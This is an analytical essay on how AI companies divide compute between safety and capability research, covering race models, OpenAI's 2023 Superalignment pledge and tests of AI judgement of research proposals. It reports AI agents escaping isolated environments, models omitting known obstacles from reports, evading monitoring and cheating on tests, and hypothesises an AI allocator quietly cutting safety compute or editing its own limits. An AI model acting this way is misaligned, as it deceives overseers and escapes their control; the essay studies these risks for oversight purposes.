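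OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard safety is to measure. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of the company's agents escaped their isolated environments over several months, and that the attack on Hugging Face was larger and more severe than first reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI for the analysis. If specialists struggle to measure a past failure, a budget committee will find it even harder to estimate how much next quarter's experiments would reduce the risk of an unknown one.

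The cost of safety research is easier to see. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. A manager who gives a chip to a safety experiment can therefore often name a customer who would have paid to use the chip.

A company without rivals would have this bias too if it judged managers by quarterly results, but rivalry makes it stronger because missing a target may also mean losing a lead. Automation would not remove the bias, because an AI allocator scored on benchmarks and revenue would favour the projects that improve them. A human manager may realise that the figures leave something out and set them aside, but this helps only if the manager's superiors forgive the missed target.

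### What insiders say

People inside the companies describe the pressure in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

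The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, but did not call for a pause. They blamed "intense competitive pressure" for making it impossible for any company to slow down alone, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI also said the world may at some point need to pace AI development, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

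A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and almost a quarter signed anonymously. They are not a representative sample of AI workers, because they chose to sign and nearly half came from one company. They also wrote about the speed of development, not about how companies divide their compute. But the list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who are in a good position to know how competition affects research.

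The signatories agreed more about the pressure than about how to respond to it. In comments reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Others were more urgent. Axios reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

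Schulman's preference conflicts with the race models if the companies rely on promises alone. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down fails because each lab gains by speeding up again while the others keep the pledge. Gan expects the same pressure to persist under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They accepted safety controls and outside audits, but no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

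Anthropic's chief executive made a similar diagnosis that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warning that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. He had come to think that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities as well as invest in safety. He argued that researchers could not have used a pause well in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models do show what can go wrong, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

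Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to NPR. The limits on speed required agreement from the other companies, and Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.

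The competitive argument predicts that order. Anthropic acted alone on the step that slows it only a little and left the one that would slow it a lot for everyone to take together. But in November it postponed its next pretraining run without waiting for its rivals, which the argument explains less well.

Executives also have reasons to emphasise the pressure. Doing so makes their own conduct look unavoidable and helps the case for rules that bind everyone, which would relieve them of a burden. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that calls for such rules "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". But a company that wants a rule for this reason must be feeling the pressure, so the motive gives more reason to doubt the executives' virtue than their claim that the pressure exists.

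### Where the argument is weaker

Some safety research also helps a company compete. This capability spillover gives even a selfish allocator a reason to fund safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe. In the worked illustration, if each chip spent on safety also advanced the product half as much as a chip spent on capability, the equilibrium safety share at m = 19 would double from 5 to 10 percent.

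Whoever allocates the compute would still favor safety research that customers will pay for, such as work that makes agents follow instructions or stops them damaging a customer's files. Customers are less likely to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers. A company could therefore spend a respectable share of its experiment compute on safety while neglecting the research that matters most for keeping control of later systems.

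Another objection is that the leading companies are few and watch one another closely. Competitors who meet repeatedly can respond to restraint with restraint, which they can't do in a model where everybody chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. When neither is ahead, both pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, and race otherwise. Self-interest can thus produce a pause without government intervention, provided the firms act early enough.

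Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safety. The same happens in the worked illustration when the commitment is small. If A could bind itself to spending 7 percent, B would raise its own share from 5 to about 5.7 percent, and A's chance of a safe win would rise slightly, from 11.2 to 11.5 percent. The promise to spend 20 percent did not improve A's chance.

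But B has to believe the promise. Companies can see each other's products and benchmark scores but usually not each other's compute budgets, and Gan points out that a secret advance still improves a cheater's odds. Better information about capabilities might not help, since it made the leaders take more risks in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In Gan's model, the share of compute that labs put into capability research also rises with the number of labs, from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. At least five large US companies are in the race, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China.

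The assumption most open to dispute is that leaders care only about winning. Many of them say they fear a catastrophe, and some have made sacrifices that fit Amodei's idea of a race to the top. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines how much this fear could change each side's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if racing is dangerous enough, a side that expects its rival to pause would rather pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

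The switch from one game to the other depends on how a leader weighs catastrophe against victory. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the leader prefers mutual restraint only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. Leaders who hold such views and weigh catastrophe heavily would have a selfish reason to keep an agreement on restraint, unlike the labs in the worked illustration, which treat a disaster as no worse than coming second.

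But a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and in one of them everyone races because they expect the others to. A human allocator who sincerely fears a catastrophe may still cut safety compute if rivals seem likely to cut theirs. The essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part of any agreement, and a company can't provide either to its rivals just by having good intentions.

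## Whether AI systems would allocate compute better or worse for safety

A company that let an AI system allocate its compute would have to give the system targets. The obvious ones are those its managers already have, such as benchmark scores, revenue and release dates. With those targets, the system would have the same reasons as a manager to take chips from safety research, and it could act on them faster.

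If an AI system moved a thousandth of safety research's remaining chips to other work every hour, no single move would be worth a complaint, but after 90 days safety research would have only about 12 percent of its original chips. A manager who wanted a cut that large would have to tell the team and get other people to carry it out, and some of them might argue, leak the figures or resign. Software can reassign chips without anyone's cooperation, so the same cut would probably meet fewer objections.

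### What an AI allocator might do better

The opposite view is that AI systems could protect safety compute better than managers because they have no bonus or promotion to win and no investors to face. If a company told an AI system to keep safety research at 10 percent of experiment compute, it could hold that figure through a product launch, when a manager might be tempted to borrow the chips for a week. It could also log every transfer and the reason for it.

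Ordinary scheduling software can hold safety research's share of compute at 10 percent. The benefit comes from the fixed rule, and executives who can change it can still give in to pressure. An AI allocator adds something only where the decision takes judgement, such as which of two experiments should get the chips.

Logs are useful if they are complete. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An allocator that did the same might record that a safety project was a poor use of compute and omit that it never received the chips it needed. OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests. Scheduling software can record where the chips went without relying on the model's account, so that part of the log is more trustworthy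 than the model's stated reasons. Minutes of human meetings are incomplete too, but a board can question the people who attended.

### How well models judge safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Other researchers would match them an estimated 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Every other model scored close enough to 50 percent to have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

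To build the test, Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A Claude model inferred questions that might have prompted them and wrote 135 new proposals answering such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion.

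This filter makes human judgement look better than it usually is. When proposals answered the same question, the researchers' first preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards and reached 68 percent only where researchers felt strongly confident after talking. About a quarter of the disagreements came from different expectations about the science, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 17 percent came from somebody misreading the proposal. Human experts therefore have an advantage over models when one proposal is clearly better, but on closer choices they may do little better than chance.

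Some of the models' errors look fixable. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the rubric in their instructions discouraged this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points.

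Two other weaknesses matter more for an AI that allocates compute. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, so a company can't assume an AI will judge proposals consistently. Fable 5 needed a lot of reasoning to reach 60 percent and scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting. An AI that made thousands of quick allocation decisions might do no better than chance on the safety projects among them.

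A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might well improve both scores, and it isn't obvious which would improve more.

### From choosing a proposal to dividing a budget

Choosing the better of two safety proposals, as in TASTE, is only part of dividing a compute budget. TASTE contains no capability proposals, so neither the researchers nor the models had to weigh a safety experiment against a more capable product. The original human proposals were also similar in size, each requiring one or two researchers for four months and up to $15,000 of compute a month. An allocator has to decide how much compute each project gets, and whether a tenth safety experiment is worth as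 much as the first. TASTE's answers also record which proposals researchers preferred, and these may not be the ones that would have worked.

The test is therefore more informative about choices within a safety budget than about the size of that budget. It is still somewhat relevant to the size, because an allocator that can't tell a strong safety proposal from a weak one can't easily estimate how much a cut would harm safety research.

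Models do much better when a research problem comes with a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, allowing 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost, though the uncertainty in the efficiency estimate is large (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

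Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose results come quickly and are easy to check. Some concerned safety, including making models resist adversarial prompts, so an AI could get more out of a safety budget on problems of this kind. But someone other than the AI had already decided which problems were worth solving and how to score the answers.

Models are weaker at devising projects of their own, even outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas, such as code generation and machine learning systems. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. An allocator that judges proposals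 by how well they read would therefore overrate those written by agents.

AI systems' proposals fall short in capability research too, mainly in turning a direction into a promising experiment, so this result complicates the idea that they fail only at safety research. But a bad capability experiment usually produces a disappointing score within days, and the allocator can correct its mistake. Mistakes in safety research are harder to catch because a bad experiment may produce a reassuring result that nobody has reason to question.

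### Pursuing the score

Training by trial and reward can teach a model to pursue a high score at the expense of the purpose behind it, which is usually called reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security startup, measured how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often pick up the habit in training, when a check rewards them even though they have skipped the work.

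These rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11 percent probability of cheating and the next lowest probability was 39 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

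There are also signs that models are cheating less. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that METR saw the older Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one test. In TasteVal, an automated auditor flagged no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models. This result is somewhat less reassuring because the auditor was built on Opus 5.5, one of the four models.

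Even a low cheating rate could matter for an AI allocator, because it would make many decisions. One that made hourly decisions and cheated in 0.8 percent of them would cheat about 17 times in a quarter, and at 4.1 percent it would cheat about 89 times. Rates from test scenarios may not carry over to budget decisions, however. Cheating also distorts the information that any allocator, human or AI, uses. If a model exploits a flaw in an evaluation, the capability experiment that produced the model looks more successful than it was, and similar experiments may get more chips next time.

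An allocator can also follow every rule and still fail to do what its users want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, to be very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, although he adds that most of the feedback he saw was negative. If a company told such a model to maximise research progress per chip-hour and measured progress by benchmark gains, the model could follow that instruction and leave safety research with almost no compute.

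*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic created a reward-seeking version of Claude for research. It also reports that the company paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because it was concerned about what its models were learning from the training data about how to act. Because Anthropic made the reward-seeking model on purpose, the model isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. The pause is better evidence that the company thought its normal training had a problem.

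### Why measurable work would get more compute

Capability research has more results that a computer can check, such as benchmark scores, training speed and the error rate on held-out data. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls work of this type "number-go-up tasks" and observes that AI companies are automating more and more of it in capability research. Some safety work is also of this type, such as making models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. It is much harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on a smarter model, because that model does not exist yet.

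This difference could reduce the safety share even if the allocator were honest and valued both kinds of research equally. Suppose a company has equal numbers of safety and capability projects, all the same size, with true values that follow the same bell curve. The allocator's forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with true value for capability projects and 0.2 for safety projects. A sensible allocator adjusts unreliable forecasts towards the average, so few safety projects look outstanding. If it gives compute to the most promising quarter of all projects, about 22 percent of its picks are safety projects. If it has enough compute for only the top tenth, it picks almost none.

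An allocator with better judgement of safety research would do less damage. With a correlation of 0.5 for safety projects, they would get 38 percent of the places when the company funds the top quarter and 19 percent when it funds the top tenth. The correlations are invented, but the example shows how poor judgement of safety proposals can shrink the safety budget, and it suggests that scarcer compute makes the problem worse. A human manager who can forecast benchmark gains better than safety results would have the same bias, but TASTE gives some reason to think that the bias would be larger for current models.

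frmsaul proposes building more benchmarks for safety research, which would let AI systems take over the measurable part and free human researchers for the rest. That would probably raise safety's share under an AI allocator. The extra chips would go to whatever the new benchmarks measured, however, so people would still have to decide which measures mattered and protect the work that had none.

### Human and AI allocators, with and without a rule

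The effect on safety of having humans or AI systems allocate compute depends on whether the company has a binding safety rule, meaning a minimum amount of compute for safety research that neither its executives nor its AI systems can lower.

| Allocator | Binding rule | Likely effect on the amount of safety research | Likely effect on its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Falls under competitive pressure, with recoveries after incidents | Favours problems that already hurt the company |
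| AI | No | Falls at least as far if the targets are the same, and possibly faster | Favours work with checkable results |
| Human | Yes | Stays at or above the floor | Depends on the reviewers' expertise and time |
| AI | Yes | Stays at or above the floor if the AI cannot alter it | Efficient on measurable problems, weak on the rest |

The strongest evidence is about humans allocating compute without a rule. Race models predict that they will underfund safety work, and OpenAI's quarterly budgets reportedly left a safety team short of compute. But the pauses of 2026 show that managers can restore safety work quickly when they see a danger.

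The prediction for an AI allocator without a rule combines results from tests of different skills. Race games are closer to the actual decision because players trade safety against progress, but in the games described earlier they choose between a safe and an unsafe move and never divide a stock of compute. Language models varied less than people in one of those games, so if several companies used similar models as allocators, it might be less likely that one of them would keep its safety compute when the others cut theirs. An AI with well-chosen targets could still allocate compute better for safety than a manager with bad ones, so the evidence doesn't show that an AI would always be worse.

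A binding floor on safety compute raises the amount of safety research whether humans or AI systems allocate the compute, so the remaining difference is how well they use it. Human experts are better at choosing among proposals when someone with relevant knowledge can tell which is better, while AI systems are better at running experiments on problems with a reliable score. A company could let researchers choose the safety problems and let AI systems plan the experiments for each one.

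An AI allocator also makes the floor more vulnerable. After OpenAI's July incident, a company should not assume that a limit written into its own software would hold. It would have to store the floor where the allocator could not edit it and keep a separate count of the chips. Executives can't hack the scheduler in the same way, but both they and an AI could try to relabel other work as safety research.

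### Approving an AI's recommendations

Many companies may end up having an AI system recommend how to divide the compute and a human committee approve the recommendation. This could combine fast analysis with human judgement, but the committee may have little time to use its judgement.

The researchers in TASTE had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. They still misread some, and their preferences agreed clearly better than chance only when they felt strongly confident after discussion. A committee that had to approve sixty projects in two hours would have two minutes for each. It would also be reading AI-written summaries, which may oversell projects and omit known obstacles. The committee would probably accept most of the AI's recommendations, including any bias towards measurable work. It would do better to spend the two hours discussing ten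 of the projects, chosen by safety researchers who had reason to disagree with the AI.

The default also affects whether time pressure protects safety research. If the AI's recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects, a committee that runs out of time has in effect approved it. Requiring a named person to approve any cut would instead leave safety research with last quarter's share when time runs out.

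A company could also rely on the AI to recognise which decisions need a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model fills routine gaps with sensible assumptions but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. But a transfer of a thousandth of the safety team's chips might never look consequential, even if the system made one every hour. The company would have to add up the changes since a person last approved the budget and block further cuts once the total reached a set limit.

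## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 is the best-documented case of managers deciding how much compute a safety team gets. The company had publicly promised a specific percentage of its compute, so outsiders can compare the promise with accounts of what the team received.

### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

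The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more capable systems. In *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike said that the team had about 20 people and probably wouldn't exceed 100 within the four years. He expected most of its growth to come from virtual researchers, which the team could add just by buying more chips.

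Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that the figure had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He said that if it had been much larger, people could have doubted that OpenAI would keep the promise, since it still wanted to train leading models. He called it the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and thought it might exceed all the others combined. He said the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask. He was fairly optimistic that the team would get more compute if it had a good way to use it.

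### The refused requests

By mid-May 2024 the team no longer existed. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

The team's chips came from the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, according to Kahn's sources. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

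Even so, the team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a problem close to the one Anthropic gave its agents in 2026. But one source said the team lacked the compute to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. When the staff rebelled, he said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The company soon rehired Altman. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until the following May. Kahn's sources said that he played no role in directing the team after the crisis, and that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

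Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever. In posts reported by CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point. He added that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research had become increasingly difficult. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Less than ten days later, the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee and said it was training its next frontier model, as Fortune (2024) reported.

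The evidence for a shortfall is good, though it comes mostly from one side. Leike complained under his own name, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team received far less than 20 percent. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. But people who knew the team's work well may also have sympathised with it, and the executives who refused the requests didn't explain why. Kahn doesn't report how much compute the team received.

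Five sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis in November 2023, while another said that the team had struggled from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the beginning and then get worse. But if the shortage began before the crisis, the crisis can't have caused it.

### What "20 percent" could mean

Leike said in 2023 that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. The pledge was therefore for a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of what the company might own later. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20 percent as it acquired more chips, Leike said it would depend on how things went.

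Many people missed the distinction. The South China Morning Post reported in its headline that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Even Wiblin, who interviewed Leike at length for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced the project as receiving "over 20%" of the company's computational resources, though he later raised a listener's objection that the pledged amount might end up small compared with OpenAI's future compute.

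If a company gives safety research a fixed amount of compute equal to 20 percent of its 2023 stock, safety's share of the total shrinks as the company grows. If total compute doubles every year, the share falls to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three. If it triples every year, the share falls to about 0.7 percent after three years.

The pledge also left open how much of that fixed amount the company owed in any one year. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate it. The promise might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table applies these readings to a company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year. The bottom row shows 20 percent of all compute, which much of the public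 took the pledge to mean.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| A fifth of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If this company promised a fifth of all its compute, it would have to supply 300 units over the four years. Under either of the two weakest readings, it would have to supply only 20, a fifteenth as much, and it could do so with about nine days of its compute in the fourth year. The doubling rate is an assumption, and the orders that Leike counted would reduce the dilution somewhat. For example, if OpenAI had already ordered enough chips to double its stock, the dilution would have started a year later.

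If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute to the last year, executives could have given the team 1 or 2 percent in the only year it existed and still kept the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. But few people would have been impressed in July 2023 if OpenAI had promised 1 percent immediately and the rest in 2026.

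### Who was supposed to get the compute

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Because the company had answered yes, it did not have to give the senators a percentage.

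Kwon also wrote in the letter that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August, describing a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced by NDTV, 2024).

Critics called this a rewriting of history. OpenAI had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and the critics said everyone, including people at the company, had understood the compute to be for the team. They also said the pledge had helped recruit researchers, who then didn't get the resources they had been led to expect.

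The record partly supports OpenAI on this point. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. Within weeks, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that his team might develop a method and that another team, better at running things at large scale, might then use much of the compute. At least one critic came to accept this, but still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying Leike's team compute without a plan for when it would get some.

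OpenAI's case is weaker on what kind of work counts towards the pledge. In 2023 it pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. A year later it was counting "safety efforts" of every kind. If compute used to check ChatGPT for misuse counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI can meet the target without running any more experiments on how to control superintelligent systems.

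Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", as the senators had in their question. A reader could therefore easily think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute, although the revised promise was easier to keep than the original.

### Why the team went short

Many former staff favour competitive pressure as the explanation. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a continuing shift towards products and commerce. Leike had foreseen such pressure in 2023, although on releases rather than research budgets. He told Filan he worried about a company losing perhaps a billion dollars for every week it held back a model because some experts had doubts.

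Kahn doesn't report where the chips denied to Superalignment went. Competition probably explains the decision if executives gave them to customers or to the next big training run, but not if they gave them to another safety project. Kahn also gives no refusal rate for other teams, so we can't tell whether executives treated Superalignment worse than other research groups that wanted more than their budget.

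A more personal explanation is that, after the board crisis, executives who had just fought to bring Altman back had little reason to help a team whose co-leader had voted to fire him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to the 2023 announcement, later said the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI also accused him of sharing sensitive information, which he denies. A feud could explain why access got worse after November, but not a shortage that had existed from the start. Kokotajlo's worries about the company's culture also began before the crisis.

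Executives may have doubted that the team's research was a good use of chips. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that they preferred testing models in development to working on theories about much later ones. Leike had told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was yet ready to run at scale, and executives who agreed might reasonably have held back most of the compute.

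But saving compute for later is different from refusing it to a team that says it can use it now. The team was asking for more chips while its budget was still far below the pledge, and Kahn's source said the shortage had stopped projects. Altman and Brockman also set out their approach only after the dispute became public, so it isn't clear that this approach guided the earlier refusals.

The pledge's vague wording explains why the Superalignment team found it hard to stop executives from using the chips for something else, though not why the executives wanted to. If the pledge had specified a number of chip-hours per quarter, the team could have pointed to the shortfall. Instead, it could only argue with the executives who had refused it the chips about what the promise meant.

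The most likely explanation is that scarce chips and commercial demands made executives reluctant to provide the compute from early on, and the crisis then removed the team's best advocate. How much each contributed is uncertain because the people who made the decisions haven't explained them. Even if the feud mattered most, safety compute depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues, which is poor protection.

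The episode is a strong counterexample to the idea that safety compute is secure as long as people allocate it. People made these allocations, OpenAI had publicly promised the compute, and one of its founders led the safety team, yet the team still received less than promised. The episode is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Outsiders learned of the shortfall because OpenAI had named a figure and people resigned, and a company that quietly gave its safety team everything it asked for would not have made the news. It is also unclear whether an AI allocator would have done better. It might have refused the same requests if it had the same targets, but granted them if it had been ordered to supply a fixed number of chips every quarter.

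It is also unclear how much alignment research OpenAI lost. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. But he also said some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The compute for those projects would count towards the pledge even though the original team no longer existed.

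### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's later statements on safety describe teams, tests and grants more often than shares of compute. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI published before an AI summit in Paris, doesn't mention the 20 percent. This omission is weak evidence about the pledge, because the document covers promises OpenAI made at two earlier summits.

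In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the fund totals more than £27 million and that most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said in its announcement that leading AI companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs a lot of compute, because independent researchers often can't do it. If that is right, outside grants can't make up for a shortage of chips inside the company.

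In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system would add 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it monitors. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge because it is a fraction of the monitored activity's compute, not of all OpenAI's compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored activity used 10 percent of the company's compute, monitoring would use another 2 percent. Monitoring isn't research, but it could count towards a promise about "safety efforts". In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but it didn't say what share of its compute this research receives. Anthropic has published such a share, though only for a single week.

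In September 2026, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system could also do safety and alignment research. This closely resembles the Superalignment team's plan, but OpenAI doesn't reserve any compute for alignment in its progress report. In 2023, a safety team short of chips still had its 25 people, but if AI systems do most of the research, the chips a company assigns to alignment will also determine how many researchers work on it.

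## What companies disclose about safety's share of compute, and what the share buys

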